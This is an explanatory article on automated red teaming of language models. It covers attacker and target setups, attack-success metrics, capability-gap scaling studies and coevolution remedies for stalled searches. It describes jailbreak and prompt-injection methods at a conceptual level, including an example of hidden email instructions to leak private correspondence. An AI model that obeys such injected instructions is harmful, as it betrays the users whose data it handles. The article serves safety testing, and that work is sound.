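# When automated red-team attackers are weaker than the AI models they test

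## How automated red teaming works and how it can stall

Red teaming means attacking a system on behalf of the people responsible for it, so that they learn of its weaknesses before an outsider does. In AI safety, the system is usually a language model, such as those behind chatbots and software agents, and the attack is text that makes the model do something its developers have tried to prevent. Automated red teaming uses a second AI system to search for such text. This system can try hundreds of thousands of inputs, while human testers might write a few thousand. Developers use the failures it finds to measure how safe the model is and to train the model to avoid them.

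The attacker is the system that generates attacks, and the target is the model it attacks. A target that is being trained to resist the attacker is called a defender. A judge, which may be another language model or a simple program, decides whether each attack succeeded.

The two kinds of attack that come up most often are jailbreaks and prompt injections. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help it was trained to refuse for safety reasons. A prompt injection is a set of instructions that an attacker hides in material a model reads while working for someone else. Anthropic's July 2026 system card (a safety report that accompanies a new model) for its Claude Opus 5 model gives the example of an email assistant that has to summarise a message containing hidden instructions to send out the company's private correspondence.

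An automated search depends on the attacker succeeding at least some of the time. When the target becomes much more capable or robust than the attacker, every attack can fail, and the developer may conclude too quickly that the target is safe.

### From attack to training signal

One round of the search usually runs like this:

1. The attacker receives a goal, such as getting the target to break a particular policy, and writes an input meant to achieve it.
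2. The target responds.
3. The judge scores the response, either as a plain success or failure or on a scale.
4. A training algorithm adjusts the attacker so that it produces inputs like the high-scoring ones more often.
5. In some systems, developers also train the target on the attacks that worked, which makes it a defender.

*Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming* (2026) describes a version in which a goal generator supplies G goals and the attacker writes K attacks for each, so a round contains G × K attempts. The algorithm compares the K attempts at each goal with one another and reinforces those that scored better than the rest. If all K score zero, none is better than the rest, so the attacker learns nothing about that goal.

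Some systems revise the attack without changing the attacker's weights. In *The Target Agent Is Its Own Best Critic but a Poor Proposer* (2026), each failed attempt prompts a diagnosis from within the target's own session, and the attacker uses that diagnosis to write its next attempt. After K failures, the algorithm stops and returns only "failure", without giving a reason.

The large-scale use of one language model to attack another goes back to *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022). Before that, people mostly wrote the test cases by hand. The target was a chatbot built on Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters, and the attacker was the same model with a different prompt. The attacker wrote half a million questions that might start a conversation, and the chatbot answered them. A smaller model trained to recognise offensive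 language flagged 18,444 of the answers, or 3.7 percent, as offensive.

Perez and colleagues then trained the attacker with reinforcement learning, a method that makes rewarded outputs more likely, and rewarded it for drawing offensive replies. Its success rate rose above 40 percent, but 78 percent of its questions now contained the word "invisible", because asking what someone would do if they were invisible happened to work well. A penalty for drifting away from the original language model limited this repetition but also lowered the success rate. Between the weakest and strongest penalties they tried, the share of unique three-word sequences in the questions rose from 23.3 to 60.5 percent, while the success rate fell from 42.3 to 13.9 percent.

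They also tried an attacker with 7 billion parameters. Without any training for the task, it succeeded 4.3 percent of the time, slightly more often than the 280-billion-parameter one. This is only weak evidence that small attackers are good enough in general. The chatbot had just a written prompt to keep it polite and failed on one ordinary question in 27, so a capable attacker wasn't needed to make it fail.

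According to *AdversaBench* (2026), attackers in later systems tend to apply a fixed set of modifications to existing prompts instead of generating text freely, which makes it easier to tell why a given prompt worked. Perez and colleagues had suggested the more ambitious step of training the attacker and the target together so that the process would keep finding and repairing failures.

### Counting successes

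The standard measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempts that succeed. A variant, ASR@k, counts a test case as broken if any of k attempts at it succeeds. The two can differ enormously. If each attempt at a test case succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) examine a published comparison of two jailbreaking methods, one with a reported success rate of 89 percent and the other 31 percent. The 89 percent figure came from the best of 392 responses to each request, while the 31 percent figure came from a single response. With 392 tries, even an attack that works one time in a hundred has a 98 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

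The difference matters just as much for a well-defended model. For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic used Shade, an automated attacker from the security company Gray Swan, and gave it 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios. With extended reasoning on and no additional safeguards, 0.56 percent of attempts succeeded, yet Shade broke 13 of the 40 scenarios at least once. If every scenario had been equally hard, the formula above would predict about 27 broken scenarios, so the successes must have clustered in a minority of them. The average success rate can therefore be close to zero even when the attacker repeatedly breaks a few test cases.

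Judges make mistakes too. Let α be the true success rate, TPR the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. The expected measured rate is then

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two targets that both fail half the time and a judge that is 80 percent accurate on each. Because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on the two targets, one appears to fail 60 percent of the time and the other 46 percent. When the judge's verdicts are used to train an attacker, its mistakes also harm the training, because the attacker gets no reward for successes the judge misses.

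### What coevolution research found

Two-sided searches are older than language models. An evolutionary algorithm keeps a population of candidate solutions, scores them, and produces the next generation from the better ones. Competitive coevolution uses two populations and scores each candidate on how it does against members of the other. Alcaraz-Herrera and Cartlidge (2021), in *Substitution of the Fittest*, trace the idea to Hillis's 1990 work on sorting networks, which are fixed sequences of comparisons that put a list into order. Hillis replaced random test lists with a second evolving population of lists, which scored well when the networks failed to sort them. The lists acted as attackers and the networks as defenders. As one side improved, the other faced harder opposition, and the resulting networks were significantly better.

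Researchers hoped for an arms race that would continue indefinitely. They soon ran into several ways in which it breaks down, and a small invented example is enough to show the main ones. Three attackers each face three defenders:

| | Defender X | Defender Y | Defender Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker A | wins | loses | wins |
| Attacker B | loses | wins | wins |
| Attacker C | loses | loses | wins |

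Attackers A and B have two wins each and C has one, which is a reason for a selection procedure to keep A and B and drop C. Only the results against X and Y distinguish the attackers, because all of them beat Z.

The table also contains a loop in which A beats X, X beats B, B beats Y, and Y beats A. This is an example of intransitivity. *Governing Strategic Dynamics* (2025) defines a relation as intransitive when a beating b and b beating c does not imply that a beats c. It adds that intransitivity can be useful because it stops a population from settling on a single strategy too early.

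Automated red teaming can stall through cycling, in which the attacker and defender repeatedly forget and rediscover the same strategies. Suppose the attacker starts with strategy B and the defender with X. Selection favours A, which beats X, so the defender changes to Y, which beats A. Selection then favours B, which beats Y, and the defender goes back to X. Each change improves performance against the current opponent, but after four changes both sides are back where they started.

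One remedy is an opponent archive, a stored set of past opponents that new candidates must also compete against. With X and Y both in the archive, A and B each win one contest out of two, and an attacker that beats both defenders scores higher than either. A quality-diversity archive stores attacks instead of opponents. It is a grid in which each cell holds the best example found so far of one kind of attack. If A and B work in different ways, both stay in the grid even while the current defender is stopping one of them.

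Now let the same three attackers face much stronger defenders:

| | Defender P | Defender Q | Defender R | Total wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker A | loses | loses | loses | 0 |
| Attacker B | loses | loses | loses | 0 |
| Attacker C | loses | loses | loses | 0 |

C may still be a worse attacker than A, but these results don't show it. This state is called disengagement, in which one side always wins, so scores no longer separate better opponents from worse. Alcaraz-Herrera and Cartlidge write it as ψᵢ = ψⱼ for every pair of candidates i and j in a population, where ψ is the share of contests that a candidate wins. The result is a loss of gradient, meaning there is no longer any signal about which change would be an improvement. Miconi and Channon, in *The N-Strikes-Out Algorithm*, encountered disengagement with simulated creatures that competed to grab a box. Once every member of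 one population could beat every member of the other, the losing population changed only by random drift.

The defenders in the second table are as hard to rank as the attackers. Anthropic retired ART, a public prompt-injection benchmark, because of the same problem. The company's models had scored at or near the maximum for several releases, so the scores no longer distinguished one model from the next.

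Automated red teaming can stall partly because a win-or-lose score discards how close each attempt came. Miconi and Channon recovered this information by setting two members of the same population against a common opponent and comparing their scores on a continuous scale, so that a narrow defeat counted for more than a heavy one. *ACEA* (2026), a system that sets attackers and defenders of language models against each other, does something similar. When the defender blocks an attack, the system still generates the response that the target would have given, withholds it, and scores how harmful it was. This kind of scoring helps only if the failed attacks differ in some way that the judge can detect, which they don't if the target answers all of them with the same flat refusal.

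### Four explanations of an empty search

In a public challenge, people made 6,000 attempts to hijack an assistant running on Claude Opus 4.6, and none succeeded. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about prompt injection, took this as a sign that training against such attacks was having an effect. Willison still advised against deploying a system in which one successful injection could do irreversible damage, because a more sophisticated attacker might get through.

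Even with a perfect judge, an automated attacker can fail to find a successful attack for at least four reasons. One is that no attack of the kind under test would work on the target. Another is that the target has weaknesses but the attacker is too weak to reach any of them, so every attempt scores zero and the attacker has nothing to learn from in further training.

The attacker may also be repeating one kind of attack. If DeepMind had trained its chatbot to deal with questions about invisibility, most of the 2022 attacker's questions could have stopped working at once, even if the chatbot handled other subjects no better than before. Finally, the attacker and defender may be cycling through the same attacks and defenses. A search that ends just after the defender has adapted will find little, although an attack from a few rounds earlier might work again.

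These situations call for different responses. An attacker that never succeeds needs more ability or an easier opponent, one that repeats itself needs an incentive to vary its attacks, and an attacker and target that cycle need some record of their past. Perez and colleagues treat an absence of failures as evidence of low risk only "on the distribution of tested cases", which is whatever the attacker happened to produce.

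The capability gap is the difference in general ability between attacker and target, usually measured by benchmark scores. In current practice, the attacker is often the weaker model. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) uses Qwen3-8B, which has about 8 billion parameters, as its attacker. In September 2026 Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5.1 in long conversations where an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, played the user, following personas and tactics that policy experts had written. The Shade attacker that broke 13 coding scenarios had practised on earlier models and not on Claude Opus 5, so an attacker prepared against older targets can still find failures in a new one.

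A large capability gap could leave an attacker unable to score at all, but its part in the other failures is less obvious. Repetition can set in without a gap, since the attacker that kept asking about invisibility was the same size as its target and built from the same model. The cycle between X and Y also doesn't require a gap, only two defenders that each stop a different attacker. The remaining questions are which of these failures a capability gap causes or worsens, and what then gives the attacker a useful signal again.

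## Attack success across 600 pairs of attackers and targets

A capability gap makes attacks fail, at least when the attacker has not been specially trained to attack other models. Panfilov and colleagues, in *Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming* (2025), paired 22 attackers with 29 targets and tested more than 600 of the 638 possible combinations. The models came from several developers and varied widely in size and ability. The attackers used four methods that imitate human red-teamers, so they wrote readable messages rather than searching for strings of characters that confuse the target. Their goals came from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests that researchers use to compare attacks and defences.

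Each attacker had up to 25 attempts at a request, so the success rates are a form of ASR@k.

Before the tests, the researchers removed the attackers' tendency to refuse. Many language models decline to help with an attack, so a low score would otherwise reflect unwillingness more than lack of skill. This precaution probably matters a great deal. In *Scaling Patterns in Adversarial Alignment*, Nathanson, Williams and Matuszek (2025) tested attackers that could still refuse and found a rank correlation of −0.93 between how often an attacker refused and how much harmful material it obtained (−1 would mean the two rankings were exactly opposite).

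After removing refusals, Panfilov and colleagues found that more capable models were better attackers. Attack success fell steeply as targets became more capable than their attackers.

### The gap and the fitted line

The measure of ability is the score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam that covers subjects from physics to law. A few points mean more near the top of the scale, so subtracting one percentage from another would be a poor measure of the gap between attacker and target. Going from 90 to 95 percent halves a model's errors, while going from 50 to 55 percent removes only a tenth of them.

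The logit function allows for this. It takes a proportion p, divides it by what is left over, and takes the natural logarithm:

logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)).

A score of 50 percent has a logit of 0, 73 percent has a logit of about 1, and 88 percent about 2. The step from 90 to 95 percent is 0.75 on this scale, the same as the step from 50 to 68 percent. The capability gap is then

gap = logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score).

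A positive gap means that the attacker is the more capable model. An attacker that scores 73 percent has a gap of +1 over a target that scores 50 percent. If they swap roles, the gap is −1.

The success rate is also a proportion, so Panfilov and colleagues put it through the same function and fitted a straight line for each target:

logit(ASR) = k × gap + b.

Here b describes how the target fares against an attacker of equal ability, and k describes how quickly that changes as the attacker gets stronger or weaker. The median values across targets are b = −0.79 and k = 1.73.

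For a gap of +1, the right-hand side is 1.73 − 0.79 = 0.94, a logit that converts to a success rate of about 72 percent. At a gap of 0, only b remains and the rate is 31 percent. At −1, the sum is −2.52 and the rate is 7 percent.

Each extra unit of gap multiplies the odds of success by e^1.73, or about 5.6. An attacker needs a lead of roughly 0.46 units to succeed half the time. Against a target that scores 70 percent on MMLU-Pro, the attacker would have to score about 79 percent.

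The attack success rate falls smoothly as the target becomes stronger relative to the attacker, with no sudden change where the two are equal. The decline begins while the attacker is still the stronger model. The rate never reaches zero, which matters for training because a very low success rate has different consequences from no successes at all.

### Forecasting a human attacker

Human attackers don't become more capable with each new model release. Panfilov and colleagues apply their curve to a human attacker of fixed ability, and they expect such attackers to become less effective as targets improve.

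If a human expert scored 90 percent on MMLU-Pro, the median values of k and b imply that the expert would succeed on 31 percent of requests against a target with the same score. The expert's success rate would drop to 11 percent if the target's score rose to 95 percent, and to a little over 2 percent if it rose to 98 percent.

Those last figures are rough, because a few faulty exam questions can shift a logit a lot when the score is near 100 percent. The forecast also measures a person's skill as an attacker only by their exam score, even though people can spend weeks on one target, share what they learn, and get help from a capable model.

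The 6,000 failed attempts to hijack the assistant running on Claude Opus 4.6 fit the forecast but don't confirm it, since training against such attacks could have produced the same result even without the capability gap.

### Targets that depart from the trend

Four early models in Meta's Llama series resist attackers far more capable than themselves, even though the median line implies that those attackers should succeed most of the time. A target's robustness therefore depends on something besides its general ability, and the obvious candidate is its refusal training.

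The results of *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents* (Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver, 2025) show a similar mismatch. Four attackers held ten-turn conversations with nine targets to try to get help with 70 harmful requests. DeepSeek-V3 gave the most harmful grade of answer to 90 percent of the requests, compared with 33 percent for Llama 3.1 70B, an older and generally less capable model, and 3 percent for Claude 4 Sonnet.

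These differences make the fitted line harder to interpret. Newer models tend to be more capable, and their developers have also had longer to work on safety training. If capability and safety training improve together, attack success will fall as target capability rises, even if safety training causes the entire decline.

The line is also least dependable for some of the strongest targets. The individual fits for OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro are weak, probably in part because few attackers in the study could match these models. When most success rates are close to zero, there is little variation for estimating a slope, and the forecast for very large gaps relies mainly on results from weaker targets.

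### Exam scores and attacking skill

An MMLU-Pro score is only a proxy for skill at attacking. Panfilov and colleagues found that attack success correlates more strongly with scores on the exam's social-science questions than on its STEM questions. They link this to persuasion, and they advise developers to measure how persuasive and manipulative their models are before release.

The explanation is plausible for conversational attacks, but the correlation is only modest evidence for it. Models that do well in psychology usually do well in chemistry too, and with 22 attackers it is hard to tell which of two closely related scores matters more. A direct test would be to train an attacker in persuasion without changing its other abilities, then check whether its success rate rose.

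Hagendorff and colleagues show that attacking skill can diverge widely from general ability. All four of their attackers were reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. DeepSeek-R1 obtained answers with the highest harm grade for 90 percent of the requests, Grok 3 Mini for 87 percent and Gemini 2.5 Flash for 71 percent. Qwen3 235B did so for only 13 percent, although it belongs to the same generation and is not a weak model. It often revealed its plan to the target, and sometimes it switched roles and began defending against the attack it was supposed to carry out.

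Those percentages are out of 70 requests, with results pooled across all nine targets, so they are not success rates for single conversations. The comparison between attackers is still fair because each had the same chances. It is less clear that Qwen3 235B would do badly in the 600-pair study, because Hagendorff and colleagues used the attackers as released by their developers, and removing the model's refusals might have made it mix up the attacker's and target's roles less often.

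The closest study to an independent replication, by Nathanson and colleagues, compares models by size instead of exam scores. The researchers ran more than 6,000 exchanges between models with 0.6 to 120 billion parameters and had three language models judge how harmful the replies were. Average harm rose with the logarithm of the attacker-to-target size ratio, with a correlation of 0.51, which accounts for about a quarter of the variation between pairs. Harm scores varied more between attackers than between targets. Because refusals were closely tied to harm, larger attackers refusing less often could explain part of the apparent effect of size. The researchers call their evidence exploratory.

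### What extra compute buys

A weak attacker might make up for its lack of ability with more attempts. The 600-pair study doesn't rule this out, because it allowed only 25 attempts. The defender can also be trained more.

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) studied both attackers and targets in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*. Most of their targets were classifiers, models that sort text into categories such as spam and legitimate email. An attack succeeded if it made the model misclassify an example it had previously classified correctly, so the researchers did not need a fallible judge. The targets ranged from 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters.

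Size alone protected models on some tasks but not others. On film reviews, one attack fooled the smallest model in the Pythia family almost every time and the largest less than 20 percent of the time. On spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million. On a task that involved comparing word lengths, size made no apparent difference.

The pattern was clearer among chat models that had already been through safety training. The larger ones were consistently harder to jailbreak, which Howe and colleagues attribute to larger models learning more from each training example. If they are right, capability protects a target mostly by making its safety training more effective. That would help explain the downward slope in the 600-pair study and the exceptions to it, since a capable model with little safety training would get little protection from its capability.

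They then trained the classifiers on successful attacks. In each round, they attacked the current model, added 200 new examples to a pool, and trained on a mixture of attacked and ordinary text. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack success rate from above 90 percent to below 20 percent.

Howe and colleagues plotted the compute an attacker needs to keep its success rate at 2 percent against the defender's training compute, with both axes logarithmic. A slope of 1 would mean that the attacker has to double its compute whenever the defender does. The slope was below 1 at every model size they studied, so the attacker could maintain its success rate by increasing its compute by a smaller factor than the defender did. With a slope of one half, for example, the attacker would only have to double its compute when the defender quadrupled its own.

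Larger models still helped the defender, because they took more compute to attack when the compute used for defence was the same. If the trend continued, attacking would eventually take more compute than defending, but none of the models in the study had reached that point.

Training also protected the models unevenly against unfamiliar attacks. The attacks used in training added text at the end of the input. When the researchers moved that text slightly before the end, the larger models kept most of their robustness, but no model reliably resisted attacks that placed the text at the beginning. A model can therefore become much more robust to the attacks used in its training while remaining vulnerable to others.

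Unlike the attackers in the 600-pair study, these are search algorithms, so they have no exam score that could fall behind the target's. The strongest, GCG, uses the target's internal calculations to estimate which small changes would bring an attack closer to success. It can therefore use a failed attempt to improve the next one, which may be one reason success rose smoothly with compute even against trained targets. GCG requires access to the target's internals, which outsiders rarely have for commercial models.

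Studies from 2026 generally show that compute helps attackers, but within limits. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) compares Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters and finds that larger targets take more compute to attack, but their resistance to jailbreaks does not increase in proportion. In *Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models*, Wang, Balashankar and Chandrasekaran (2026) tested four families of attack and described success as rising quickly with compute at first, then levelling off. Methods in which a language model rewrites its prompts tended to use compute more efficiently than methods based on numerical optimisation.

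*GPT-Red* (2026) also finds that extra compute raises an attacker's success rate against a defender from the GPT-5 series. A low score on a small compute budget can therefore understate an attacker's ability. Once the success rate levels off, though, more attempts of the same kind add little, and the attacker needs a better method or more skill.

### Low success before training

The 22 attackers in the 600-pair study no longer refused harmful requests, but they had not been trained to attack other models. Their results therefore show how well general ability transfers to red teaming. Panfilov and colleagues acknowledge that attackers trained specifically for the task may not follow the same curve.

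How much a weak attacker can learn depends on how often it succeeds during training. If a training algorithm compares eight attempts at the same request, the attacker learns only from informative groups, which contain both a success and a failure. A rough calculation shows how common these groups would be at different gaps between attacker and target, assuming that the fitted success rate is the result of 25 independent attempts and that all requests are equally hard.

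| Gap | Success within 25 attempts | Success per attempt | Informative groups of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 72% | 5% | 1 in 3 |
| 0 | 31% | 1.5% | 1 in 9 |
| −1 | 7% | 0.3% | 1 in 41 |
| −2 | 1.4% | 0.06% | 1 in 220 |

At a gap of −1, an attacker that looks nearly harmless would still get about 25 informative groups in every thousand. If training on those groups improves the attacker slightly, the next thousand will contain more of them, and progress can speed up. At −4, by the same calculation, only one group in about 7,000 would be informative, and a training run of ordinary length might never produce one.

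Real requests vary in difficulty, which can help the attacker. If a few are much easier than the rest, most early successes will come from those few, and the attacker can learn from them before moving on to the harder ones. Shade's successes against Claude Opus 5 were clustered in this way.

The fitted curve therefore can't show whether a weak attacker is unable to learn. One attacker with only 4 billion parameters learned to break frontier targets after a suitable course of training.

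## Evolving bit strings and the loss of selection pressure

A language-model attacker's success rate is usually the only measure of its skill, so it is hard to tell when the attacker has stopped learning. When that rate is zero, the attacker could be improving, standing still or getting worse. *Caring versus Sharing* (Cartlidge and Bullock, 2003) avoids this difficulty by studying disengagement in a game called Counting Ones. The players are strings of ones and zeros, and a string's ability is the number of ones it contains. The algorithm that evolves the strings uses only the results of contests between them, but the researchers can also count the ones and compare the contest scores with real progress.

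### The game

The researchers evolve two populations, hosts and parasites, with 25 strings in each. Each string has 100 bits, all zeros at the start. In every generation, each string meets five randomly chosen opponents from the other population. The string with more ones gets a point, and a draw gives each side half a point.

To produce each member of the next generation, the algorithm picks five strings from the same population at random and copies the one with the highest score. Each bit of the copy then has a 3 percent chance of mutating. A mutated host bit becomes a one or a zero with equal probability, while in the main experiment a mutated parasite bit becomes a one 75 percent of the time. This bias makes the game easier for the parasites. Many real problems are similarly lopsided. In Hillis's work on sorting, for example, finding a list that was hard to sort was easier than finding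 a network that sorted well.

The bias also determines where a population ends up if nothing favours its better members. Suppose a string has n ones and a mutated bit becomes a one with probability b. The average change per generation is then

0.03 × (100b − n).

A host with 90 ones loses an average of 1.2 per generation, and a parasite with 90 loses 0.45. With mutation alone, hosts settle at around 50 ones and parasites at around 75. Selection pressure, the tendency of better strings to leave more copies, has to outweigh this loss for a population to stay above those levels.

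### From engagement to drift

At first the two populations overlap. Some hosts beat some parasites, scores vary within each population, and strings with more ones leave more copies. The parasites pull ahead because their mutations help them more often, and soon most of them win all their contests.

The few parasites that still lose are the only useful opponents. A parasite with 80 ones beats a host with 75 and loses to a host with 85, so it shows which host is better. A parasite with 95 ones beats both, so it doesn't distinguish them. Ordinary selection makes the fewest copies of the parasites that sometimes lose, as Cartlidge (2004) explains in *Rules of Engagement*, a doctoral thesis that extends the experiments. Each generation therefore tends to contain more parasites that beat every host, until every host scores 0 and every parasite scores 1.

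Choosing the highest scorer out of five is then the same as choosing at random. Copying and mutation continue, so both populations drift towards their baselines. The average distance from the baseline shrinks by 3 percent per generation and halves in about 23 generations. In that time, a host population that averaged 90 ones would fall to about 70. The scores stay at 0 and 1 throughout, so they don't show that either side is getting worse.

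In a typical run at a parasite bias of 0.75, the populations came close to the maximum of 100 ones between generations 100 and 150. They were disengaged until about generation 175, recovered, and were disengaged again from generation 250 to 500. Each recovery began only when chance mutations brought a host and a parasite close enough for the result of a contest to change.

At a bias of 0.9, the populations disengaged within 50 generations and never recovered. Their baselines are 40 ones apart, compared with 25 at a bias of 0.75. If the bits are independent, a drifting host would match or beat a drifting parasite in about one contest in 7,800 at a bias of 0.75, but only one in tens of billions at 0.9.

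Drift doesn't always harm both sides. Alcaraz-Herrera and Cartlidge (2022), in *Using coevolution and substitution of the fittest*, ran a similar game with a bias of 0.25 for hosts and 0.75 for parasites. Both populations had reached about 50 ones when they disengaged, around generation 150. Without selection, the parasites then drifted up to 75 while the hosts, the weaker side, fell to 25. When both biases were 0.5, the populations stayed engaged and found strings of all ones.

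Larger populations and more contests per string make disengagement less likely, though they don't rule it out. Disengagement can leave the hosts worse off than if their opponents had never evolved. Cartlidge tested hosts against random strings, drawn afresh each generation with anywhere from 0 to 100 ones. Most of these strings were too easy or too hard to separate the hosts, but usually a few could. The hosts stayed at about 60 ones, compared with 50 for disengaged hosts and about 90 for hosts that coevolved with parasites and stayed engaged.

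### Rewarding parasites for losing sometimes

Cartlidge and Bullock proposed a remedy, which is to stop rewarding the stronger side for winning every contest. They call it reduced virulence, after the harm a parasite does to its host. A parasite that kills its hosts too quickly has less time to spread. The myxoma virus, for instance, killed more than 99 percent of infected rabbits when it reached Australia in 1950, but it became less deadly over the following years.

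A parasite's fitness, which determines its chances of being copied, is

f(x) = 2x/v − x²/v².

Here x is the parasite's score divided by the highest score that any parasite achieved in that generation, and v is the virulence, set between 0.5 and 1. (Cartlidge and Bullock write it as λ, and later papers use v.) If the best parasite wins all its contests, x is simply the share of contests won:

| Share of contests won | Fitness at v = 1 | Fitness at v = 0.75 | Fitness at v = 0.5 |
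|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25% | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| 50% | 0.75 | 0.89 | 1 |
| 75% | 0.94 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 100% | 1 | 0.89 | 0 |

At v = 1, more wins always mean higher fitness, as in ordinary scoring. At v = 0.75, a parasite has the highest fitness, 1, when it wins three quarters of its contests. Winning all of them gives it a fitness of 0.89, the same as winning half. The algorithm copies whichever of five strings has the highest fitness, so only their order matters, and even this small difference can determine which string is copied.

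In the run at a bias of 0.75, switching v from 1 to 0.75 at generation 250 prevented the second, longer disengagement. The researchers kept the same random seed, so the two runs were identical until then. When they used v = 0.75 from the start, the populations stayed engaged throughout, both at this bias and at 0.9.

Switching to v = 0.75 after the populations had disengaged at a bias of 0.9 had no effect, because if every parasite wins every contest, every x is 1 and every parasite has a fitness of 0.89. This is no more informative than a score of 1 for all. Cartlidge confirmed this by starting runs with the populations already disengaged, and the time until they first re-engaged was the same at all three levels of virulence.

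Virulence did matter after that first contact. When a single parasite loses a contest while the rest win all of theirs, ordinary scoring makes that parasite unlikely to leave any copies, and the populations separate again. Reduced virulence gives that parasite the most copies, which keeps the populations in contact.

Cartlidge also ran the game 50 times at each of many settings, with parasite biases from 0.5 to 0.99. The populations spent more generations disengaged as the bias grew, and fewer as virulence fell. Lower virulence helped most when the bias was large.

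The main objection to reduced virulence is that it weakens the pressure on the hosts to improve. To isolate this effect, Cartlidge made a single population compete against itself, which ruled out disengagement. Strings averaged 99.1 ones at v = 1, 94.8 at v = 0.75 and 75.1 at v = 0.5. Lower virulence is therefore worthwhile only if disengagement would have done more harm.

The reduced settings were usually worthwhile on a harder problem. Cartlidge evolved networks of 45 comparisons to sort lists of 13 numbers, with the lists as parasites. Both reduced settings produced better networks than ordinary scoring, especially in small populations, where disengagement is most likely. Ordinary coevolution did no better than testing on random lists until the populations reached 100.

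### Variety without engagement

Cartlidge and Bullock used a matching game to compare this remedy with a seemingly simpler one, greater variety within each population. Whether ones or zeros counted in each contest depended on chance and the parasite's own makeup. To win, the host had to match at least 30 of the parasite's bits of the kind that counted, and a good host could do so in either version.

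To encourage variety, the researchers used resource sharing, which divides the credit for beating an opponent among all the strings that beat it, so a string gains more from beating opponents that few others can beat. The hosts split into two groups, one whose strings were mostly ones and another whose strings were mostly zeros. Each group won about half its contests, and neither evolved to win both versions. Reducing virulence to 0.5 instead produced hosts that could win both versions.

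Variety can even increase during disengagement, because drifting strings become less alike while their scores stay the same. Similarly, a red team could collect a thousand very different attacks, but if they all fail, their scores don't show which is most promising.

### Virulence that changes during a run

A fixed v is a compromise, because low virulence is useful when the populations are about to separate but harmful when they are evenly matched. Cartlidge first tried adjusting v using a measure of engagement based on how many different scores appeared in a population. Five contests with possible draws allow 11 scores, and engagement ranges from 0 if only one appears to 1 if all 11 do. One version set v equal to engagement, with a minimum of 0.5.

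In the population that competed against itself, this version reached 99.2 ones, so it avoided the drawback of a fixed low setting. On sorting networks, it performed about as well as fixed virulence.

Cartlidge and Ait-Boudaoud, in *Autonomous virulence adaptation improves coevolutionary optimization* (2011), developed a method that became known as AVA. It changes v in every generation t according to the population's average score, X:

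vₜ₊₁ = vₜ + Δₜ

Δₜ = μΔₜ₋₁ + α(1 − μ)(τ − Xₜ).

The target score τ is 0.56, and v tends to fall when a population averages more than that and rise when it averages less. The constant μ = 0.3 carries over part of the previous change, and the learning rate α = 0.0125 keeps each step small. If a population wins everything, v eventually falls by 0.0055 per generation, so it takes about 45 generations to fall from 1 to 0.75. The populations at a bias of 0.9 separated in roughly that time. AVA therefore uses a faster rule for the first few generations.

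AVA was more efficient on sorting networks and maze navigation than either fixed virulence or a method that stored past opponents. But it replaces one setting with three, and the values that suit one problem may not suit another.

### Substitution of the Fittest

Alcaraz-Herrera and Cartlidge designed *Substitution of the Fittest* to work without any such settings. The algorithm takes the difference δ between the two populations' average scores and acts whenever δ has grown since the previous generation. With n strings in each population, it calculates

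κ = n × δ^(1/δ), rounded up.

In the weaker population, copies of the κ best strings replace the κ worst, while in the stronger population, copies of the κ worst replace the κ best. With 25 strings in each population, a difference of 0.2 replaces one string per population and a difference of 0.5 replaces seven.

The method's obvious drawback is that it deliberately discards the stronger side's best strings. It also can't re-engage populations that have fully disengaged. At δ = 1, κ equals the whole population, so the algorithm replaces 25 strings with the same 25. Like reduced virulence, it works only while some scores still differ.

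In the 2022 follow-up, Alcaraz-Herrera and Cartlidge ran 100 trials of 1,000 generations for each of 55 combinations of host and parasite bias. The table gives the number of combinations in which each method met a given standard:

| Standard | Fixed virulence | AVA | Substitution of the Fittest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engaged throughout all 100 trials | 11 | 22 | 35 |
| Engaged throughout at least 90 trials | 29 | 42 | 45 |
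| A host reached 100 ones in all 100 trials | 18 | 16 | 17 |
| Best host averaged at least 90 ones | 34 | 36 | 35 |

Substitution of the Fittest kept the populations engaged most often, but this did not make the hosts better, partly because the populations under AVA sometimes disengaged only after a host had reached 100 ones, when little remained to gain. No method got hosts to 100 ones when the host bias was well below 0.5, because mutation removed ones too quickly. When the biases were furthest apart, such as 0.1 and 0.9, AVA's hosts came closer to the maximum than those of the other two methods.

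The same researchers then evolved meal and exercise recommendations, starting one population from the user's preferences and the other at random. This time AVA kept the populations engaged more reliably than Substitution of the Fittest, but Substitution of the Fittest produced better recommendations. Fixed virulence at v = 0.75 prevented little more disengagement than using no remedy. Selection can act on the populations while they stay engaged, but how much they improve also depends on what each method does to their best members.

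### Attackers and frozen targets

The names "host" and "parasite" can be misleading in red teaming. An attacker sets problems for the defender, as a parasite does for a host, but the defender is usually the side that wins every contest. Reduced virulence would therefore mean rewarding the defender for letting some attacks through.

No developer would want to do that to a model meant for release, but the developer can do something similar by training the attacker partly against weaker models that it sometimes beats. The target stays as robust as before, and the developer can still use it for the final test.

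The Counting Ones results also suggest that practice can be too easy. Strings that competed under the lowest virulence stalled at 75 ones even though they were fully engaged. An attacker that trains only on weak targets might likewise stop improving before it can break a strong one, so its targets probably need to get harder as it improves.

One way to choose suitable opponents is by how much they spread out the other side's scores. *Novelty Search in Competitive Coevolution* (2014) describes earlier work that rewarded individuals for producing this spread. Cartlidge considered a similar rule but preferred reduced virulence, which usually takes less computation and is easier to adjust. A red team that already has results for several attackers on several targets could calculate the spread with little extra work.

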